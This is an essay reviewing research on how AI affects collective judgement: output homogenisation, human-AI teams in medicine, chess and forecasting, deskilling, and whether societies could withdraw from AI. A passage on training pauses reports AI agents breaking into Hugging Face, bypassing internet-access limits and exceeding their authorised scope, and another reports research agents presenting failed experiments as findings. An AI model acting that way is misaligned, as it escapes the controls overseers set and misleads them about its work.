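Using several AI models could preserve a society's variety only if the models differed enough, and Jiang and colleagues argue in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that they don't. In their best-known example, they asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They report that the answers formed just two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

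Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and reanalysed some of the original researchers' data. The new answers formed one very large group and many small ones. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% included a river and 13.6% a weaver, which appeared less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In the original data that they could obtain, from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

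For someone worried about sameness, answers that fall 90% into one group are hardly better than answers that fall into two groups. If 80.5% of answers contain a river, two people who each ask for a metaphor for time will both get a river about 65% of the time. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and many people would also think of a river. No one involved collected metaphors from people for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much variety a person loses by asking a machine.

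The larger dispute is about measurement. Researchers turn each answer into a long list of numbers and calculate how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Jiang and colleagues treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. As a baseline, they used answers to unrelated questions, which typically score about 0.1. Almost any answers to the same question look convergent against that baseline, because two poems about the sea resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe.

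Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas in response to the same question. Between 20 and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains after the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have refuted one.

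In the experiments, changing the instructions also reliably made the answers more varied. Anyone can therefore get more variety by rewording a request, without needing a developer to retrain the model. The model can already produce the unusual metaphors, but most people won't ask for them, and a default that nine in ten users accept can still shape what a society reads.

Shared errors matter more for collective belief than shared metaphors. A flood forecast suffers if two chatbots make the same mistake about tides, but not if they both compare time to a river. The Oxford findings are more relevant here because models from different companies tilted posts in similar directions on several political topics. Competition between companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if each model had its own slant.

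### Reasons to expect variety to survive

People don't copy everything they read. Acerbi, who studies how culture evolves, argues that culture resists sameness. One plausible reason is that the more common AI's style becomes, the more a writer gains by dropping it. If 90 out of 100 job applications open with the same polished sentence, an applicant gains by writing a different one. People who avoid words because they sound like AI are doing this on a small scale.

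This works best where people can see what others are doing and get some credit for being different, as novelists and advertisers can. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk of flooding can't see that their neighbours received the same answer, and gets no credit for holding an unusual view. Variety in style may therefore recover on its own while people's factual beliefs go on converging. Some of that convergence would be welcome, since a town gains nothing from disagreement about simple facts, such as where its tide gauge used to stand.

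AI can also teach people things they wouldn't have found by themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that board game players have improved after exposure to programs that beat the best humans. They had hoped for something similar from their debaters, who did use more facts after coaching but became at most slightly more persuasive. Knowing that the machine wins by writing 294 words in under a second doesn't help a debater much, whereas a player can study a program's move for a week and then use it.

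### Who chose the slant

These experiments are mainly evidence about how much weight machines have in people's conclusions. The experiments with slanted assistants are close to the test in the flood forecast example, because writers are randomly assigned to see the slanted suggestions. A shift of about an eighth of the scale is a large effect for a few minutes' work, but it leaves most of what people thought beforehand in place. Without further contact with the machine, most of the effect of a single conversation seems to disappear within a year, so these experiments don't show that the influence is irreversible.

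The experiments offer less evidence that machines set a society's direction. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of the real conversations showed a severe tendency to hand moral judgement to the chatbot. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing people giving up their own aims. In the persuasion experiments, researchers picked the side the AI would argue for. Outside the laboratory, a company often makes that choice. The Oxford team rebuilt a feature of X in which Grok explains posts, and found that it was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line, which told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

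That result fits the view of Farrell and colleagues, who expect whoever owns the system to hold the power. The edited posts fit it less well, because several companies' models slanted them in similar directions even though the researchers had told the models to preserve the meaning. The slant may come from the training data, from the people who rated the models' answers or from some decision inside the companies. If no one chose it, it is a small, real example of what happened to the salt marsh in the invented town's plans.

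## Whether human judgement still improves the joint result

An unintended slant does less harm if people notice and correct it. Heylighen's slogan about "something plus brain" implies that people will always have something to add. Researchers can check this by comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The result is called complementarity if the two together do better than either alone.

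### Two advisers

Suppose a harbour master asks two advisers whether each of 100 storms will flood the quay, and each adviser gets 80 right. If they make the same 20 mistakes, he gains nothing by asking both, and their agreement may make him too confident.

Suppose two advisers are each right about 80 of 100 storms. If their mistakes are independent, both are right about 64 storms, only one is right about 32, and both are wrong about 4. A harbour master who always knew whom to trust would get 96 right. One who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would get 64 + 16 = 80 on average, the same as either adviser alone. Complementarity therefore requires that the advisers make different errors and that someone knows whom to trust in each case.

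Both conditions get harder to meet as one adviser improves. Suppose one adviser is an AI system that is right 95% of the time and the other is a person who is still right 80% of the time. They disagree about 23 storms, and the AI is right about 19 of those. To beat the AI alone, the harbour master has to pick the right side in more than 83% of the disagreements. If the AI is right 99% of the time, he needs more than 96%. The person is still right about a few storms that the AI gets wrong, but it is hard to tell these from the person's mistakes. Heylighen's slogan can therefore be false of the pair's decisions even though it is true of their combined knowledge.

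### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

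Two tasks from one of those studies show the split. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% and people with the AI got 69%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On bird photographs, people alone got 81% and people with the AI got 90%. If human and AI errors were independent, the highest possible combined score was about 95%, so these people were choosing well between their own answers and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, but did not test this.

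In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI using 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

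The comparison is demanding because it uses hindsight to pick the better of the person and the AI, while a hospital or a council has to choose beforehand. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that adding human judgement always helps. Combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may have differed in other ways.

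### Doctors who ignore good advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. According to that review, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors with ordinary reference material had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the doctors so little.

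Doctors have done better in some later studies. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw an AI assistant's answer and its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with a specially designed AI system averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% for those with the usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the teams was too small to rule out chance, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's performance.

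Part of the problem is that people can't tell good advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as finding skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time. The researchers propose that the person and the AI answer separately, and that a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. In simulations using the existing answers, this method beat ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

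The joint result does not always beat the AI alone, though. In a typical 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person about 34 times, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. Someone who always followed the AI would gain about 8 correct answers over a person without it. In these disagreements, the second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which also gives a gain of about 8. These are rough averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that the second person helped mainly by stopping the first from ignoring good advice.

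Two people can improve on a more accurate AI system by outvoting it if their errors are independent. If each person is right 80% of the time, both will be right 16 times as often as both will be wrong. A majority vote of the two people and the AI system is therefore more accurate than the system alone, as long as the system is right less than about 94% of the time. If the people tend to make the same mistakes, that threshold is lower.

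The best evidence that humans and AI systems do better together than either does alone comes from larger mixed groups. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written medical cases with those of five language models. The software gave a diagnosis full marks if a doctor or model had listed it first, half marks if second, a third if third, and so on. It then weighted those marks by how accurate doctors, or that particular model, had been on other cases, so nobody had to judge whom to trust on a given patient.

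The groups that mixed doctors and models beat groups of only doctors and groups of only models. Most of the models were better than the average doctor, but when a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor named it 30 to 38% of the time. However, the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and each missed the correct diagnosis in at least a third of cases. Newer models presumably leave doctors fewer errors to correct, and a new test is needed to show whether correcting them is still worth a doctor's time.

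Human errors also overlap. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who diagnosed cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and simulated committees of them reached 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6%. People who had AI help during the task made more varied mistakes than those who had none, so AI help doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike.

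### The end of the chess team

For a time, people and chess programs played better together than either did alone, even though the programs could already beat the best human players. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed people to consult chess programs during play, and human–computer teams, known as centaurs, consistently came first (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024, *Modeling the Centaur*).

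The teams' advantage may have been smaller than the results suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 team performances with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later program to evaluate the moves. Teams had 85 of the top 100 scores for choosing the move that program rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

In centaur chess, the person usually decided which program to believe when several disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). The programs then became so strong that choosing between them stopped being useful. Programs with different styles later made it useful again, but by then a program could make the choice. DeepMind researchers combined up to ten versions of their chess system AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

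Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment shows why people lost the job of choosing between chess programs' moves. They paired a program that imitates strong amateurs with one that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between them. Against a common opponent, the first program alone scored 0.40 and the second 0.35, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A manager with expert knowledge of chess raised the pair's score to at most 0.50. A manager that started with no knowledge of chess, but learned from results when to trust each partner, scored 0.54.

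A third manager could simulate how the rest of the game would go, which no real player can do. It scored 0.80, so the pair had far more complementary knowledge than the ordinary managers could use. Shoresh and Loewenstein then made the self-taught partner stronger. Once the gap between the players was large, neither ordinary manager could beat the stronger partner playing alone, though the third manager still did. The weaker player still had better ideas on a few important moves, but the ordinary managers could no longer tell which ones.

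Few games are now won in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, writes that he won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a margin of 12. Strong events now regularly end without a win. People may still add a small improvement that isn't enough to beat a nearly perfect opponent, but the results don't show it.

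The essayist Gwern drew the general lesson that no useful team of person and machine (a "centaur") will last more than ten years, because the person soon becomes a liability (posted by avturchin, 2018, as *Gwern about centaurs*). A commenter objected that chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players. This is a good reason to doubt the ten-year limit, since a chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each, while a town gets hardly any such feedback on its flood policy. Gwern replied that people who had held up centaurs as a model for other work had also generalised from chess.

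### Forecasters and researchers in 2026

AI has quickly caught up with people at forecasting the news, which is much less tidy than chess. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that people still outperformed AI, but that on current projections AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI matched superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, on the institute's own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times reports in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, with people third and fourth.

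A tournament is a loose test of whether human judgement still helps. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, likens such wins to exhibition matches. It also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the people the machines beat were probably working with AI themselves. AI also seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought it was still worse at these than top superforecasters. This matters because a council choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts.

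A worse forecaster can still improve a better one's estimate. Suppose neither tends to guess too high or too low. If σ is the typical size of each one's errors and ρ is the correlation between them, some weighted average of the two will beat the AI alone whenever

ρ < σ(AI)/σ(person)

If the AI's typical error is half the person's, the person can help as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the best average gives her about a tenth of the weight and has a typical error about 2% lower than the AI's alone. Equal weighting makes it about 24% higher. The gain is small and easy to lose, which may be why the developers of the best AI forecasters look to other models for complementary errors. Hindustan Times describes systems that combine language models from different companies and have them debate the answer. As in chess, machines can both produce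 answers with different errors and choose between them.

The evidence from AI research is less settled, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research under human supervision, a figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can complete some research tasks that last four to eight hours but that, by the company's own figures, more than half of those successes still needed human help. Neither figure shows how good the work would have been with more or less human involvement.

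Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test that did not depend on a company's own scoring. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of access to a language model and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

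The agents mostly failed at judging their own work. They tested promising ideas on tiny datasets and presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers, whom the agents had to consult, never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and pointed out many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A human supervisor could have helped a great deal by telling them on the second day to drop the idea.

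Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, are also known for expecting AI to change the world slowly. But a repeat of one project with another company's model produced similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews for others to check. They plan further tests with newer models. Research judgement is one of the better-supported cases in which people still improve the result, though the experiment provides no evidence that this will last.

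### Being right and knowing what to want

In all these cases, we can check who was right against a fact, such as a biopsy result or the outcome of an election. Group decisions often can't be checked this way. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator presented in 2024, works on such decisions. One language model drafts statements that a group might accept, and another predicts how strongly the members will endorse them. The members criticise the drafts, and the system revises them.

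*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. So an AI may combine people's views better than a person does. But leaving the participants out could not have improved the AI's score, because a good statement was defined as one they endorsed.

The same paper cites a criticism of this measure by Volpe, who argues that a system built to find consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not want discussion steered towards agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a more modest aim. "Common ground" can be points that people accept for the sake of the conversation without believing them, and a mediator can also clarify what they disagree about before they vote.

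*Habermolt* (2026) goes beyond mediation to AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so their attention limits what a faster mediator can achieve. An AI representative might predict its owner's opinions very well, but what the owner thinks is still the standard for whether a prediction is right.

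The same distinction applies to the town on the tidal river, which could accept the AI's flood forecast in full and still vote against the barrier. Suppose that in ten years no engineer, alone or in a team, can improve on the forecast. People would no longer be making the town's beliefs more accurate, but judgements about what the town should want could still come only from them.

However, people may not keep this role for long once others do the work. Kulveit and colleagues would add that institutions listen to people partly because they need them. A simpler problem is that people often find out what they want by doing the work. An engineer who surveys the quay meets the fishermen and learns that they need the river open at low tide. A councillor who chooses from three plans that software has drafted can reject them all, but she may never learn that a fourth was possible.

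Whoever chooses the questions also influences the goals, and machines have begun to choose some of the questions. A founder of the forecasting company Mantic says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced forecasting models can come up with their own questions about the future as well as answer them. The town's planning software influenced goals in a similar way when it ranked projects by insured damage alone and the salt marsh dropped out of the plans.

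The reply shows how people could lose the role, but not that they must. Someone who has never laid a brick can decide what kind of house she wants, and people have directed experts this way for centuries. But she has to understand the plans well enough to object, and the builder needs a reason to ask her. The experiments on doctors, chess and forecasting can't show whether either of these conditions would last, because in each the researchers or the rules of the game had already fixed the goal.

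## Whether people could withdraw or change course

If people stop understanding the plans software makes for them, they can in principle switch it off. Heylighen relied on this when he wrote in the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ that the global brain would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. How reassuring this is depends on whether one person leaves, everyone leaves together, or people stay and change the rules.

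One person who leaves has no noticeable effect on the system, and she may not leave it completely. If she closes her chatbot account, her bank, doctor and newspaper will still use AI, and, as Schneider points out, nobody can tell exactly where such a network ends.

If everyone had left in 2000, the web that Heylighen described would have stopped, because it ran on people's clicks. Today it would not stop completely, because AI agents place orders and send each other messages, and they would continue until their owners turned them off too. Collective thinking would survive. The FAQ grants that a society has a kind of collective mind even without information technology, because ideas change as people pass them on, although new insights used to take decades. If everyone left together, they would therefore mostly lose speed, as long as they could still do the work themselves.

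### Why nobody wants to leave first

Suppose each of *n* people gains 3 points by using an AI assistant, mostly in time saved. But each user also stops asking questions in public and writing up what he finds, so everyone, including him, loses 5/*n* points in shared knowledge. If all *n* people use the assistant, each loses 5 points in total and ends at 3 − 5 = −2, which is worse than the 0 they would each have had if nobody used it.

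If one person stops, she gives up 3 points and saves only her own 5/*n*. In a group of 1,000 that saving is 0.005 points, so her total drops from −2 to −4.995. Stopping alone leaves a person worse off in any group of two or more, even though nobody is addicted and everyone understands the problem.

In a large group, the results depend on the share of people who stop:

| Share who stop | Each person who stops | Each person who continues |
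|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | −2 |
| One person | about −5 | about −2 |
| 60% | −2 | 1 |
| 70% | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everybody | 0 | – |

People who stop do better than before only if more than 60% stop together. Even then, each of them would gain almost 3 points by going back, so an agreement to stop would need some way to hold people to it.

Changing the rules can work better than leaving. Suppose a law made the assistant's owner publish its most useful answers, with users' names removed, and this reduced the damage from 5/*n* to 2/*n* per user. Everyone could then keep the assistant and end at 1, which is more than the 0 they would get if they all gave it up. But it is difficult to find someone with the power to impose the rule.

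The example also assumes that people can get back to 0. If years of use had taken away 3 points' worth of each person's skill, a joint exit would leave everyone at −3, and staying at −2 would be better even for people who could act together. Gutoreva and colleagues call this danger the "Sovereignty Trap", a state in which independent judgement is too hard to reclaim, but their position paper doesn't measure how hard that would be. Whether people could withdraw therefore depends on how much shared knowledge AI use destroys and how much skill it takes away, both of which researchers have begun to measure.

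### Questions that people no longer ask in public

The obvious candidate for the shared loss is the 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. According to earlier research summarized in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used programming languages fell most, and the people who left were mainly newer users with few ties to the site. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) compares questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release with those from the three years after. Easy questions declined almost only in topics where the site already had a lot of material, while difficult questions became more common in all topics.

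This is less alarming than the 25% figure alone. The thousandth question about how to sort a list adds very little to what programmers know, so almost nothing may be lost when someone asks it in private. The loss of newer users worries me more than the loss of their questions. Many people who answer hard questions presumably began by asking easy ones, so if beginners stop joining, the site may eventually run short of experts. We can't tell from question counts whether that is happening.

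A smaller site has shrunk much more. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a question-and-answer site for developers on the Ethereum blockchain. They asked 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. This resembles the example because someone who asks people instead of AI now typically waits almost four times as long.

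But AI can explain only part of the site's decline. Contributors with a reputation score of at least 10,000 wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022, so most of the experts had left before chatbots could have driven them away. Interest in Ethereum may also have changed. The remaining questions also don't concentrate on subjects that people find harder to answer, as one would expect if people were now taking their easy questions to AI.

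### What people can do once the AI is off

The best evidence about skill in real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

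The centres switched the AI on or off according to randomly chosen dates, but this comparison is between two periods, so something else may have changed between them. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The harm to patients is harder to judge. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and no fewer cancers, but both were so rare that chance could have affected these results.

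I doubt that these doctors forgot how to find adenomas through lack of practice, because after the AI was introduced they still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the study without it. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI wasn't prompting them. If so, the drop in detection could be easy to reverse.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either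 group's performance between the periods before and after AI. They suggest that the loss Budzyń and colleagues found in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested.

The difference may have other causes. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors.

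Experiments can show cause more clearly, though over minutes instead of months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems. One group had a chatbot already loaded with the solutions, and the other worked alone. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, the chatbot group solved 71% of these problems and the other group solved 77%. The earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding people probably left more weak solvers in the chatbot group.

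The loss depended on how people had used the chatbot. Those who said they mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The two groups had similar scores at the start. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may simply have cared less, especially as their pay didn't depend on solving the problems.

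A person who still has the skill may also fail to use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested whether people notice when an AI is wrong. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). In the first, 359 people tried seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

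That figure makes people look more gullible than they were, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without the AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. With it, they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, people would benefit from an AI that was right only 37% of the time, provided they trusted it exactly as much as this one. The effect on confidence is more troubling, because someone who feels sure of an answer has less reason to ask the retired lock-keeper. People with the AI rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

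None of this evidence shows that dependence is irreversible, and the Norwegian trial suggests that it often isn't. But almost all of the evidence comes from people who had learned to do the task before they had AI. A town whose last hydrologist retired without training a successor would have no skill to recover.

### Pauses and legal powers

Developers have shown that they can pause some AI training, at least briefly. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

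OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes a broader pause for the company's most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company then shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

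These decisions are good evidence that people still direct what developers build, since the companies gave up time in a competitive market. However, the companies were reacting to incidents that happened on particular dates, most of them with an identifiable victim. The salt marsh in the invented town disappeared from the plans over ten years, and no single day's change would have triggered a pause. A pause in training also leaves in place the assistants people already use, so it can't show whether users could manage without them.

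Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand information, have a model evaluated and, in serious cases, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are only two months old, so it is too early to know how readily the Commission will use them. Dependence on a model would make them harder to use. If a hospital's doctors could no longer work well without a model, an official who withdrew it would be blamed for any cancers the doctors then missed.

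A country that banned AI on its own would face a version of the problem in the example. In the FAQ, Heylighen concludes that the global brain could not stay split into rival Cold War-style blocs for long. He argues that small differences in the speed of development compound until the slower bloc opens up to the faster one. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the first will be 63% larger after 50 years.

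The argument assumes that the bloc with more AI keeps growing faster. If AI use slowly destroyed skill and shared knowledge, the bloc without it might catch up, though voters would have to wait a long time to find out. The EU has avoided this risk by continuing to use AI and setting conditions for companies that want European customers. That is the more promising course in the example too, but it works only if the rules address the shared loss, such as a site losing its experts. A rule that stops a model from helping hackers doesn't address that loss.

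### Remedies and what they cost

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes making AI answers harder to accept. Several AI agents would present conflicting arguments, with one as devil's advocate, so that the user has to judge between them. The unexpected disagreement should interrupt the habit of accepting a fluent answer. The paper offers a theory and a plan for research, which would use eye movements, pupil size and brain activity to distinguish people who are thinking hard from people who are confused.

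Related methods have had some success. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor prevented part of this loss. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among people without pay or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones.

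Even so, the paid participants got only 45.5% right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they did without it. The method also requires someone who already knows the answer, so it would be of little use for a once-in-a-century flood.

The main drawback of friction is that it takes time, and a company that adds it may lose impatient users to one that doesn't. Xu and colleagues had a program classify 1,223 research papers on how people interact with AI. In early 2026, 67.3% favoured smoother use and 13.1% defended users' independent judgement. A program's labels are only a rough guide to what researchers want, but the market probably favours smoother use too.

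Another remedy is to consult several models. Suppose three models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on only one question in 1,000, and they will disagree on 27% of questions, so the user will know to check those. If they all make the same mistakes, they will be wrong together on one question in ten and will never disagree. The user therefore has the most work to do when the remedy is effective, with 27 disagreements to settle in every 100 questions. Xu and colleagues warn that closely related models tend to agree on a shared error when they debate each other, and the evidence on homogenisation gives some reason to take this seriously.

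Labels could show whether two answers have different origins. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems that record where information came from. For the hospital's 20-minute journey, a label would have shown that all four copies of the figure came from one press release. But every newsroom, search engine and chatbot along the way would have to preserve the label, and readers would have to look at it. Warnings about bias failed to protect the people who wrote with a slanted assistant, so I expect labels to help software more than readers. A search tool could use them to count the four copies as one source, even if readers ignored the labels.

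Marchal and colleagues also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. A modest version would be a record that only people may write. The invented town could pay someone to read the tide gauge by hand every day and record the result in a book. This protects the kind of first-hand evidence that limits a dominant source's influence. But a sensor makes the same measurements more cheaply, and the town would pay the salary for perhaps decades before anyone needed the book. A larger archive would also have to keep out AI text, using detectors that sometimes make mistakes. Marchal and colleagues offer a framework, but the idea still needs a practical trial.

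Finally, an institution can do some of its work without AI so that its staff can still work without it. The Polish centres did roughly this by accident. Their AI was off on randomly chosen days, and detection fell on those days, so frequent short breaks may not be enough. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether in the last phase and did about as well as at the start, which suggests that longer breaks might work better, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

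Patients would bear much of the harm if hospitals stopped using AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more of every 100 examinations with AI, and a hospital that switched it off would lose some of that benefit. AI made no detectable difference for the experienced doctors, so a hospital could ask them to work without it at little risk. They are also the doctors a hospital would need if the AI failed.
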